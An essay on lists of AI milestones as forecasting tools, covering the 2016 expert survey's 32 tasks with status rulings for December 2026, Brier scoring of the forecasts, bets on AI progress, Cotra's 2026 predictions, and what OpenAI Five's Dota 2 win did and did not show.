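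The fairest ruling for December 2026 is "disputed". AI has proved theorems that top journals would publish, and the best systems seem to do so routinely. But there is no public record of a system regularly choosing its own theorems of that standard and proving them without guidance. The task may well be feasible in the survey's sense, because a lab could ask its best system for its own conjectures and spend a year improving them, but finding out would take a test.

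In such a test, a lab could give a frozen system a field of mathematics but no list of problems, and ask for 20 papers. Lean would check the proofs. Editors from three top journals would then judge, without knowing who wrote each paper, whether it would have been publishable in 2016. The system would meet the milestone if the editors accepted at least ten. The lab would have to submit all 20, because if it could pick the best 20 out of 10,000, it would be doing much of the choosing itself.

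### The 32 tasks in December 2026

In the table below, a task counts as "met" if a public result satisfies its wording or leaves little doubt that a leading lab could satisfy it within a year. "Disputed" means a careful judge could rule either way. "2023 ruling" means the ruling is Levermore's and no later public test is known to have changed it, so a demonstration that drew little attention could overturn some of these rulings.

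| Task | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | Disputed | No direct test; Claude Opus 4.8 reached gold-medal level on linguistics puzzles (*The IOL-AI Challenge*, August 2026) |
| Translate speech in a new language after training on subtitled films | Not met | 2023 ruling |
| Translate as well as a fluent but unskilled person | Disputed | Levermore said no in 2023 and a commenter yes; current models probably pass |
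| Provide phone banking as well as human staff | Not met | 2023 ruling; needs a study of customers |
| Group images of unseen kinds of object | Met | 2023 ruling |
| Recognise a new object after one labelled picture | Disputed | Not met in 2023; hard to find an object that current models haven't seen |
| Turn a video of a scene into one from a different angle | Met | 2023 ruling |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | Met | 2023 ruling, from OpenAI's 2022 report on its Whisper model |
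| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | Disputed | Not met in 2023; needs a blind test with an expert listener |
| Routinely and autonomously find and prove publishable theorems | Disputed | 722 papers (Palazzolo, October 2026) and the Riemann hypothesis (Associated Press, November 2026), but people posed the problems |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Met | All 12 problems solved (Axiom, January 2026); top human score 110 of 120 (MAA, March 2026) |
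| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | Not met | 2023 ruling; no serious attempt known |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | Not met | No win from the screen known; general models still weak at *Brood War* (McPheeters, October 2026) |
| Play a random computer game like a novice within ten minutes | Disputed | Models play *Brood War* like beginners (Swerdlow, September 2026), but nobody drew the game at random |
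| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | Not met | 2023 ruling; no serious attempt by a major lab known |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Disputed | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual set in 2020, but Atari made many more |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | Not met | 2023 ruling |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | Not met | Demonstrations since 2024, but no timed comparison known |
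| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | Met | Half-marathon at 11:57 per 5 km (The Next Web, April 2026) |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Not met | 2023 ruling |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | Disputed | Met in 2023, on evidence about speed and not learning |
| Write simple Python, "given only" a definition and examples | Disputed | Met in 2023 if training on public code is allowed |
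| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | Met | 2023 ruling |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | Met | 2023 ruling |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | Met | 2023 ruling |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | Met | Levermore accepted Bing's essays in 2023, after the cutoff |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | Disputed | Number one on Billboard's country download chart, November 2025 |
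| Produce a song indistinguishable from a particular artist's | Disputed | Not met in 2023; needs a blind test with experienced listeners |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | Not met | 2023 ruling |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game to a layman | Met | 2023 ruling, changed from not met |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Met | 2023 ruling |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | Disputed | Not met in 2023; probably feasible now, but no test of the full task known |

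This gives 11 tasks met, 9 not met and 12 disputed, so the number met could be from 11 to 23. Better AI would settle some of the disputes but make others harder to resolve. As general models train on more of the world's code and pictures, fewer algorithms and animals are new to them. To settle the quicksort and platypus tasks, somebody would have to train a model on restricted data, or test an existing one on something discovered after its training ended.

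## Using a list to forecast and track progress

A list of milestones becomes a forecast once people predict when each one will be reached. Researchers have asked experts about the 2016 list several times since then, and other people have scored the answers or bet on similar lists.

### Three points on a curve

A full forecast for a milestone is a curve showing the chance that AI will have met it by each date. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on that curve, either the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities form) or the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years form).

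For the StarCraft task, the median answers to the first form were 2, 5 and 10 years. The survey team fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that climbs from 0 towards 100%, to each person's three points and averaged the curves from both forms. The combined StarCraft forecast, based on answers from 24 people, reaches 50% after 6 years.

One gamma curve passes almost exactly through the three StarCraft medians:

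F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/1.87

Here t is the number of years after the survey. The formula gives 9% at 2 years, 50% at 5 and 90% at 10. It also gives probabilities for dates that weren't in the survey, such as 56% at five and a half years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) points out that every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it misrepresents the view of anyone who thinks the milestone may never be reached.

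The two forms of the question get different answers, though both are about the same curve and the answers should match. The median answer was 10 years when respondents were asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a song good enough for the US Top 40, but 27.5% when respondents were asked for the chance of this within 10 years.

The effect varies across the list. Levermore compared ten tasks at the 10-year mark and found that the fixed-years form gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. For human-level AI, the fixed-years form has given later dates every time. The regression in the 2016 paper implies that people who got fixed probabilities gave dates about 29% closer, and the 2019 survey implies about 43%. (Zhang and colleagues write 57%, but that is the coefficient on a logarithmic scale.) In 2023, the fixed-probabilities form gave 17 years and the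 fixed-years form gave 34.

Nobody knows why this happens. When people are asked for the year when the chance will reach 90%, they may infer that it will get there fairly soon, while being asked for a percentage lets them write down a small number. Nobody knows which form is more accurate either, so the survey teams average the answers from both. The 10-year answers from 2016 came due in mid-2026, so somebody with the full data could now compare the accuracy of the two forms.

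### What later surveys found

| Survey | Researchers | Tasks | How the expected dates moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 32 | |
| 2019 | 296, plus 49 who had also answered in 2016 | 22, of which 18 came from the 2016 list | Earlier than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 |
| 2022 | 738 | The same 32 | Human-level AI: 2060, against 2061 in 2016 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 39, including the same 32 | Earlier than in 2022 for 21 of the 32 and later for 11; human-level AI: 2047 |

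In 2019 Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", so that people could check the forecasts later. This standard is harder to meet, because a lab has to do the task and announce it, so earlier dates should reflect a real shift in opinion. Among the larger shifts, the date for an even chance of AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved 24.7 years closer, and the date for matching the best Putnam entrants moved 29.3 years closer.

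Some of the other wording also changed, which makes part of the comparison unreliable. The 2016 LEGO task requires "non-specialized robotics hardware", but the 2019 version allows specialised hardware. Zhang and colleagues mention LEGO as a task on which researchers had become more optimistic, possibly because of the easier wording. The samples were also small, with about 36 forecasts per task, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the overall shift was more than chance. Forecasts from the researchers who had answered in 2016 did not change significantly.

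StarCraft was not among the 18 tasks. Zhang and colleagues discuss it as a milestone close to being met, but they wrongly say that AlphaStar used video input.

The Atari task shows how little warning experts may have before a milestone is met. In 2016, the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033. In the autumn of 2019, the forecast date for the same chance was 2024. DeepMind published Agent57, which Zhang and colleagues count as meeting the milestone, in March 2020, about six months after most of the 2019 respondents answered.

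For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recruited from six publication venues instead of two, and each task received about 250 forecasts instead of a few dozen. The expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks were, on average, one year earlier than in the previous year's survey. Even so, the forecast for mathematics now looks much too late. Respondents gave an even chance of AI solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis about three years after the survey, although the proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's wording, which excludes human input.

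More recent projects run surveys more often or ask about nearer dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys, which let its organisers track how opinion changes as events happen. The experts on that panel disagree widely, which a median hides. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

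AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) covers a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for the coming year. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so the organisers could compare forecasts made before and after the announcement. Forecasters also learn quickly how accurate their forecasts were when the questions can be settled within a year.

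### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

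Levermore scored the forecasts as of five and a half years after the survey. The median respondent had given the StarCraft task a 50% chance of being met by then. Levermore ruled it not met, so the forecast scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. The median respondent gave the poker task, playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, a 90% chance. Levermore ruled it met, so that forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

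The average over all 32 tasks was 0.21. To find out whether the experts had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, Levermore shifted all their dates and scored them again:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' own dates | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| All dates 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |
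| Random choices of 10%, 50% or 90% | 0.36 |

Every shift made the score worse, so the experts seem to have judged the general pace about right. Levermore estimates that they expected about 9 milestones to be met by then, and counts 10 that were. The shuffled score suggests that they also had some idea of which tasks would come first, though this rests on a single random shuffle.

Someone who knew only that AI would complete 10 of the 32 tasks, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts' 0.21. That person would have needed hindsight to know the total, but the comparison shows that the experts gained very little by rating some tasks as more likely than others.

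The method's worst weakness is its rounding. For each task, Levermore used the latest of the three forecast probabilities whose date had passed. A task with a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 10 therefore counted as 10%, though a smooth curve would put it slightly higher. Rounding down worsens the experts' scores on tasks that AI did meet. Six such tasks counted as 10% and scored 0.81 each, and these six made up more than two-thirds of the total error. The rounding helped the experts on StarCraft, where the curve above gives 56%, which would have scored a worse 0.32.

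The rulings matter nearly as much. When Levermore changed the ruling on explaining a machine's moves from not met to met, that task's score went from 0.01 to 0.81, which accounts for the entire rise in the overall score from 0.19 to 0.21. Reversing the StarCraft ruling made no difference, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Accepting Bing's history essays would have raised the overall score to 0.24, and with one more ruling of the same kind, the experts would have scored worse than somebody who always answered 50%.

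There were also few confident forecasts to check, with only one task given a 90% chance and seven given a 50% chance. Levermore counted only what labs had shown in public, although the survey asked what was feasible. Levermore also did not score the fixed-years answers, because none of their dates had arrived.

The rulings for December 2026 in the previous section allow a rough second scoring of the experts' forecasts, leaving out the 12 disputed tasks. For each of the other 20, straight lines between the three median dates give the chance at nine and a half years, which keeps Levermore's one-year allowance for feasibility. These chances add up to about 12 tasks, and AI has met 11. But the experts gave an average chance of 56% to the tasks that AI has met and 65% to the ones it hasn't. Their Brier score is 0.36, and it would be 0.29 even if every disputed ruling went in their favour.

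So the experts were about right on how many tasks AI would do in ten years, but they picked the wrong ones. They gave StarCraft an 86% chance and the Putnam competition only 6%. Levermore saw this starting in 2023, when AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding but behind them in games and robotics. Some of the error comes from the rulings, since no major lab is known to have seriously tried either Angry Birds, or Go with limited practice. Counting both as feasible would lower the score to 0.32.

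### Alexander's criticism of the 2022 answers

The blogger Scott Alexander had been scoring the 2016 forecasts independently and agreed that they looked well calibrated, but the repeat survey changed his mind. Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, concludes that the experts who had seemed accurate in 2016 were unreliable in 2022, often misjudging milestones that AI had already reached. In a comment on Levermore's post, he called the 2022 version "total garbage". Respondents had put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT met a few months later and at least one that AI had clearly met before the survey. He thought the 2016 group had probably just been lucky, unless the new experts were worse than the old ones.

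Levermore took a quick look at the 2022 data and largely agreed. The median forecast for a Top 40 song had fallen from 10 years to about 5, and the median for open-ended factual questions from 10 to about 3. Six years had passed, so someone who had learned nothing new would have said 4 years for both. Levermore had already counted the factual questions task as met, so the right answer for that task was zero years.

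The question may be part of the problem. People asked when AI will be able to do something may reasonably assume that it can't yet, and few would look up the latest results on four tasks for a short survey. The organisers could add an "already feasible" box. If many experts didn't tick it for a task that AI had done, that would be good evidence that they weren't following the field closely enough to forecast it.

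Whatever the explanation, it is hard to trust people's forecasts about a task when they don't know its present state.

### Betting on a list

Bets give people a reason to word predictions carefully and to admit when they have lost. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet that no more than one would be met by the deadline. Four were results on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run that used $1 billion of hardware or an enormous amount of computation, a robot that handles dishes about as fast as a person, and a Tesla that drives itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

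They wrote out how to settle each one. For the dishes, a video or report had to show an error rate below 1% and let people work out how long at least ten dishes took. If the two sides disagreed, they would ask the work's first author by email.

One person took the bet at even odds for 1 January 2026, with $500 on each side. Another took it for 1 January 2030, staking $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500. They would break even on that bet with a 25% chance of winning. Barnett expected to lose it but took it because the odds were good. Several readers had taken the offer to mean that he and Besiroglu expected AGI soon. Barnett disagreed, seeing a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy.

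Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett had trusted the reputation of MATH, one of the mathematics tests, as a collection of hard competition problems. After an AI system performed unexpectedly well on it in 2022, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were routine. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already outdated.

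They also hurt their chances by combining the milestones into a single bet. If the seven were independent and each had only a 25% chance of being met, the chance of at least two being met would still be about 56%. The two easiest milestones decide a bet like this, so they could learn nothing about robots or cars from losing it. A separate bet on each milestone would have been more informative.

Another problem with bets on AI is that someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, or to make money worthless, gains nothing from winning afterwards. One solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start, and for the other side to pay back a larger sum if the predicted event hasn't happened by the deadline. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky arranged their bet on the end of the world this way.

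### How long AI took to pass human players

The time between two milestones on the same task can show how fast AI improved. Korzekwa (2020) estimated how long AI took to go from beginner level at StarCraft to the top of the human range. The game came out in 1998, and people who write StarCraft programs told Korzekwa that a program that could beat a new player without cheating was probably possible from the start. AlphaStar beat MaNa in December 2018, so the estimate is about 21 years.

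Both ends of this period are uncertain. The start is based on private conversations about what programmers could have done, and the early programs played the original StarCraft while AlphaStar played the sequel. The end depends on the terms of the match, because AlphaStar could give commands faster than people do in battle. After 28 years, AI has still not met the standard of the 2016 list, which requires beating the very best players with video as the input.

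The estimate is still useful for forecasters, because it shows that knowing a program has reached beginner level may be little help in predicting when it will reach the top. A list that includes only the top level would have recorded "not met" throughout those two decades.

### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, tried a design that produces results faster. In January 2026, Cotra chose five areas and wrote two tasks for each, an easier one with about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Cotra published an early scoring on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with the position as of 13 August:

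| Area | 80% task | In August | 20% task | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
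| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |

The probabilities add up to five expected successes in the year, or about three by 13 August at an even pace. Four had occurred by then, counting the two less certain ones, which is about a third more than expected. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead, both kinds of games slightly ahead, and logistics and video on schedule.

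If nothing else on the list happened by the end of December, Cotra's Brier score would be 0.22. If the party and the four-minute film also happened, it would be 0.10.

A pair of tasks is more useful than one because, when AI can do the easy task but not the hard one, the forecaster knows roughly where it stands between them. The tasks have to be far enough apart in difficulty, though. Cotra thought the two film tasks were too close together, since making four coherent minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film.

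Cotra's milestones were as awkward to judge as Levermore's. She had two AI models do much of the checking, and they gave different answers on whether an AI had already organised a party that nobody had written about. For the mathematics paper, AI had found the results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October make that milestone easier to count as met.

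Cotra also warned that choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify made them easier for AI. A task with a clear goal is easier to train on and check. If every task on a list has a clear goal, the list will tend to overstate progress on work without one.

### Lists compared with a continuous measure

In the same January post, Cotra forecast that 24 hours would be the longest time horizon METR reported in 2026 for tasks that a system completes half the time. By early March, Planned Obsolescence was describing the software forecasts as much too conservative. Cotra didn't revisit the ten milestones until August.

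A continuous measure gives earlier warning than a pass/fail milestone because it moves with every new system. Suppose a milestone requires a system to complete 32-hour tasks half the time, and the longest tasks any system can complete at that rate go from 4 hours to 8 and then to 16. The milestone remains unmet, but someone tracking task length can see that one more doubling would be enough, and can estimate when it will come from the time between the earlier doublings.

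The 2016 list also missed progress in StarCraft. DeepMind's programs went from failing to beat the easiest built-in opponent in 2017 to outranking 99.8% of ladder players in 2019, but the list has the same entry for both dates. A ladder rating would have shown one of the fastest improvements in the game's history. It wouldn't have helped much after that, because no clearly stronger program seems to have appeared in public since 2019. A flat rating, like an unmet milestone, can mean that nobody is trying.

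The time horizon has limits too. METR measures it on software and machine-learning tasks, so it couldn't have shown that AI in 2026 was ahead of Cotra's expectations in mathematics but not in party planning. A system that succeeds at a task half the time may also be far from usable. Cotra expects poor reliability and judgement to stop AI from organising a wedding, where one mistake, such as forgetting to book the caterer, can ruin months of otherwise good work. The measure also needs tasks that the best systems still fail, so METR has to keep finding longer ones, and each revision makes the new figures harder to compare with the old.

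A list covers more kinds of work, and people outside the field can understand an entry such as "folds laundry as fast as shop staff" without knowing how a score is calculated. Each task could have several levels to show progress between entries. For StarCraft, these might be a new player, the median ladder player, the bottom of the Grandmaster league, a professional and the world champion, all under the same terms. Forecasters would give a date for each level, and each year the organisers would publish the best program's rating and note whether anyone had tried to improve it.

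## What a win at a game does and does not show

Forecasters usually put games like Dota 2 on their lists of milestones because they hope a win will be evidence of what AI can do elsewhere. OpenAI Five's win over the world champions is a good case for checking whether it is, because critics recorded their doubts around that time and OpenAI's founders have since described, some of them in court, what they learned from the project.

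### Plans and planning

In *Thoughts on Esport AIs*, written in 2018 shortly before OpenAI Five's first public match, the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted that the program used complex strategy. It had learned from self-play alone a way of switching its heroes between lanes (the paths that creeps march along) that professionals had only recently adopted. But he thought the network was following plans that the training process had made. He compared this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of animals, which behave competently without understanding why, because evolution did the planning.

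AlphaGo searched through possible continuations before each move, while OpenAI Five's network produced each action directly from its observations and memory, without such a search. Ngo found it impressive that a network could store long-term plans this way, but expected it to fail in situations its training had not prepared it for.

The one-on-one bot of August 2017 fits this description. Greg Brockman told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025 that after the bot lost to Pajkatt, who used a magic wand it did not expect, OpenAI's staff worked until 4 am to start training a new version. In its next games, the new version took so much needless damage early on that a semi-professional tester thought it was broken, until he went in to kill it and lost. It had learned to bait its opponents. The baiting made it weak at the start of a game, so the team combined it with another version. A human professional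 can respond to a strange item during the game, but the bot needed engineers to retrain it.

The evidence about OpenAI Five itself is more mixed. Berner and colleagues took a trained version whose rewards were spread over about three minutes of play and continued training it with longer horizons. It won more games at every horizon they tried, up to 6–12 minutes, though the gains shrank. The training could therefore connect an action to a result many minutes later, which is what Ngo meant by calling the training process the planner. In a 2019 paper, three of the program's developers (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski) trained a model to read the network's memory and could predict some of its goals minutes before it carried them out. So the network held something like a plan while it played, though this doesn't show that it compared several plans and chose the best one.

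A bot's odd mistakes are poor evidence that it can't think strategically. After the two losses at The International in 2018, many people concluded from a hero's badly timed special attacks that bots couldn't do so. Brockman told The Outline that a semi-professional had once dismissed the one-on-one bot because of its strange habits. A week later he lost to it and never beat it again, though the bot still had the same habits.

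Ngo predicted that if OpenAI released the program to the public, somebody would find a strange strategy to beat it. He later learned that people had already beaten the one-on-one bot this way. His prediction was only partly right for OpenAI Five. One team won ten games against it in the public Arena, but no winning strategy spread among players.

He also suggested that Dota 2 "just isn't as hard as we thought it was". Professionals study each other's styles and try to guess what their opponents expect, but a program may not need to do this if it fights precisely and responds well to a few dozen common patterns. His suggestion has held up well, since OpenAI had expected to need new methods for long-range planning and won without them. David Farhi, who worked on the project, later said, "We were bad at predicting what would be easy", according to the Computer History Museum's *Playing Games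 With AI*.

However, a game can turn out easier than expected because existing methods are better than expected. A win alone doesn't show whether this happened or the game itself was simpler than people thought. To find out, somebody has to try the methods on another task.

### Chollet's objection to unlimited practice

François Chollet, the designer of the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a broader objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer who can supply unlimited practice, or build in unlimited knowledge, can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task. The skill then reflects the practice and the developer's work, and the system may still be helpless at anything new. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill across many tasks. Leaving out the weights in his full definition, each task contributes roughly

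generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts to learn the task, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations in the test differ from those the system trained on. A system scores well if it handles unfamiliar situations with little practice and little built-in knowledge.

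OpenAI Five looks poor by this measure. It had 45,000 years of practice, or about 394 million hours. If a professional has played for 20,000 hours, the program needed almost 20,000 times as much experience. It also learned to play only a small fraction of the game's heroes, which Chollet cites as evidence that its skill didn't even extend to all of Dota 2.

The comparison slightly favors people, because they bring a lot of relevant knowledge to the game. A new player already knows that a sword hurts, that trees block the view and that five people can beat one, whereas OpenAI Five started with random actions. Chollet's formula includes human priors too, but nobody knows how to quantify them, so the ratio of 20,000 overstates the gap by an unknown amount.

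Still, a win after 45,000 years of practice is very weak evidence that the same program could learn a different game in an afternoon.

Inefficient learning is less of an objection for someone who only wants to know which jobs machines will do. If a program could drive a lorry safely after a million years in a simulator, transport companies would not care how inefficiently it had learned. Simulating years of practice can cost little, but only some tasks have a simulator good enough to practise in.

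### From Dota 2 to a robot hand

OpenAI mainly answered doubts of this kind by pointing to a robot hand. Brockman told The Outline in 2018 that the team had hypothesized that a solution to a hard game would also apply outside the game, and that the hand had proved this right. In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, the text of his speech before the match with OG, he said that the learning code "doesn't know it's meant for Dota".

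OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) describes Dactyl, a system that turns a block in the palm of a robot hand until a chosen face points the right way. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), compared with 7 for a typical robot arm. Friction and slipping are hard to simulate accurately, and practice on a real hand would take years.

The team trained Dactyl in many inaccurate simulations instead of one accurate one. They randomly varied the friction, the object's appearance and other properties, because a network that worked across all the variations would probably work on the real hand too. Dactyl collected about 100 years of simulated experience in 50 hours. Learning the task in simulation without the random variation would have taken only about three years of experience, so most of the training went into preparing for the real hand.

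OpenAI then counted how many times in a row the real hand reached its target before it dropped the block or ran out of time, up to a limit of 50:

| Training | How the system located the block | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| With random variation | Motion-tracking sensors | 13 | 50 |
| With random variation | Three ordinary cameras | 11.5 | 46 |
| Without random variation | Motion-tracking sensors | 0 | 6 |

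*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports that a robot hand learned some human techniques, such as coordinating several fingers and using gravity, without human demonstrations.

The robot hand used the learning algorithm and training code from the Dota 2 project, but its network design, settings and simulated world were different, and its network learned from scratch. Quartz's *Why are AI researchers so obsessed with games?* points out that the Dota 2 bot itself couldn't have moved the hand. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, told Quartz that he hadn't seen many systems trained on a game and then transferred to the real world, but that methods invented for games had transferred. One example is Monte Carlo tree search, a way of exploring possible moves. Researchers developed it for Go, and the European Space Agency later used it to plan the routes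 of space probes.

Jonas Schneider of OpenAI told Quartz that the robotics team used the Dota code and within a couple of weeks matched months of its earlier work. This is one team's recollection, not a controlled comparison, but sceptics should want this kind of evidence, because the code had to work on a problem nobody had in mind when choosing Dota 2.

The hand also had clear limits. OpenAI had to train a new network to switch from a block to an eight-sided prism, though the same random variations worked. With a ball, the hand succeeded only a few times in a row, perhaps because the team hadn't varied how objects roll. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself* (2018) called the hand far too clumsy for a factory or warehouse. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, partly because training data was easier to get in other fields.

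Ngo and Chollet are therefore right about the trained network, and Brockman is right about the code. Berner and colleagues make a fairly modest claim. They expect the methods to work in any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams if a developer can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel. The robot hand goes beyond this claim because it has no opponent, but training it still required mass simulation.

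The algorithm was also useful for language. OpenAI had published it as Proximal Policy Optimization before OpenAI Five existed, and in 2022 used it to train language models to follow instructions, with a reward based on people's preferences. That is better evidence of generality than the hand, though only part of the credit belongs to the Dota 2 project.

### What OpenAI learned about computing power

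Brockman considers the effect of scale the most important lesson of the project. He told Cheeky Pint that the first bot trained on 16 processor cores. It seemed to him that every week the team had doubled the number of cores and the bot had become twice as good. He wondered where the improvement would peter out, and said, "It just never did." He said OpenAI first saw with Dota 2 that more computing power kept producing better AI, though it hadn't set out to prove this.

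He gave much the same account in court in May 2026, according to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026). Elon Musk, who co-founded and funded OpenAI, had sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, testified that the Dota victory started the discussion of a for-profit company, because "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". The quotation is from an Associated Press report reprinted by AM 870 The Answer, *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Both men meant the one-on-one win of 2017, nearly two years before the match with OG.

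The witnesses had reasons to stress the cost of computing, since it helped justify the change to a for-profit company. But some of the evidence is older or comes from the other side. In July 2018 OpenAI wrote that repeating the same cycle "at increasing scale" was its main route to more capable AI. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* cites a document in which Musk's own lawyers state that the project needed more computing in 2017 and that Musk phoned the head of Microsoft to get it at a discount.

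"Twice the cores, twice as good" is a recollection, and Brockman doesn't specify how he measured "good". Berner and colleagues measured something more precise, which was how much faster training reached a given TrueSkill rating when they used more machines. In early training, eight times as much data in each step made training about 2.5 times as fast. Eight is three doublings, so each doubling multiplied the speed by

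2.5^(1/3) ≈ 1.36

Reaching the same rating therefore took less than half the time but 3.2 times as much computing (8/2.5). The team suspected the benefit would be larger later in training, when the problem gets harder, but didn't test this.

More machines also helped only if the data was good. When the software used each piece of experience two or three times instead of once, training took about twice as long. Using it eight times could prevent the system from learning to play competently. Data only a few minutes out of date also slowed training noticeably. Much of the achievement was building a system that could keep thousands of processors supplied with fresh games.

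Brockman is right that scale kept helping, but he exaggerates how much. His account is still the best reason to think the project mattered outside games, because it changed what OpenAI did next. Brockman testified that Musk supported a for-profit company, especially after the Dota win (Miller, 2026). OpenAI's spending on computing rose from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Language models account for far more of that increase than any game does.

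Forecasters treat a milestone as a measurement of progress, but a famous win can also bring in money and speed up progress.

### The tasks that limit practice

Three tasks on the 2016 list partly meet Chollet's objection, because they limit how much a system may practise.

In the Go test, the system may train on only as many games as the best players have played, or about 50,000. No known program has beaten the best players under this limit. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, came closer than the original AlphaGo, which trained on about 2,000 times the limit. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, about 98 times the limit, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

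The wording also has a gap here, because it limits the number of games but not the amount of computation. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, or 320,000 in a 200-move game, and none of these counts as a game. A lab that wanted to meet the milestone could use far more computation on each of its 50,000 games. This isn't cheating, since people also study positions between games, but it means that the task tests learning from few games rather than learning with little computation.

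To meet the Atari milestone, a system has to beat human novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play on each, with no game-specific knowledge. Researchers usually test fast learning on a set of 26 Atari games with 100,000 actions each, a little under two hours of play. EfficientZero, a program published in 2021, reached a median of 109% of the human reference score under those conditions, so it beat that score on at least half of the 26 games.

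Two hours is between five and six times as much practice as the milestone allows. The 26 games are also fewer than half of the usual set of 57, and researchers picked them partly because earlier programs could make progress on them. On the other hand, the reference scores come from a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours, and a novice should be easier to beat. The result doesn't meet the milestone, but it suggests that a serious attempt could.

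A general language model would instead have trouble meeting this task's condition on game-specific knowledge, because it was probably trained on guides to many Atari games.

**A random computer game.** The system has to play a randomly chosen game, possibly a difficult one, about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes with it. It may train on other games first. Of the three, this test is the most useful for judging general ability, because preparation helps only if it carries over to an unknown game. No published test draws at random from all computer games, but several have tried general models on games they were not built to play.

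### General models at the controls

Most of these tests use language models, which need extra software, often called a harness, to connect to a game. The harness sends the model the state of the game and carries out the model's commands. It may also keep notes, draw maps or plan routes, which makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed to the result.

| Test | What the model gets | Human comparison | Result |
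|---|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Blue*, May 2025 | Screenshots, data from the game's memory, a map of explored areas and helpers for routes and puzzles | A typical player needs roughly 26 hours | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game; a later run took about 400 hours |
| Chess at Kaggle's Game Arena, August 2025 | The position as text, with up to three retries after an illegal move | Magnus Carlsen guessed that the winner played at about 1200 Elo | OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final |
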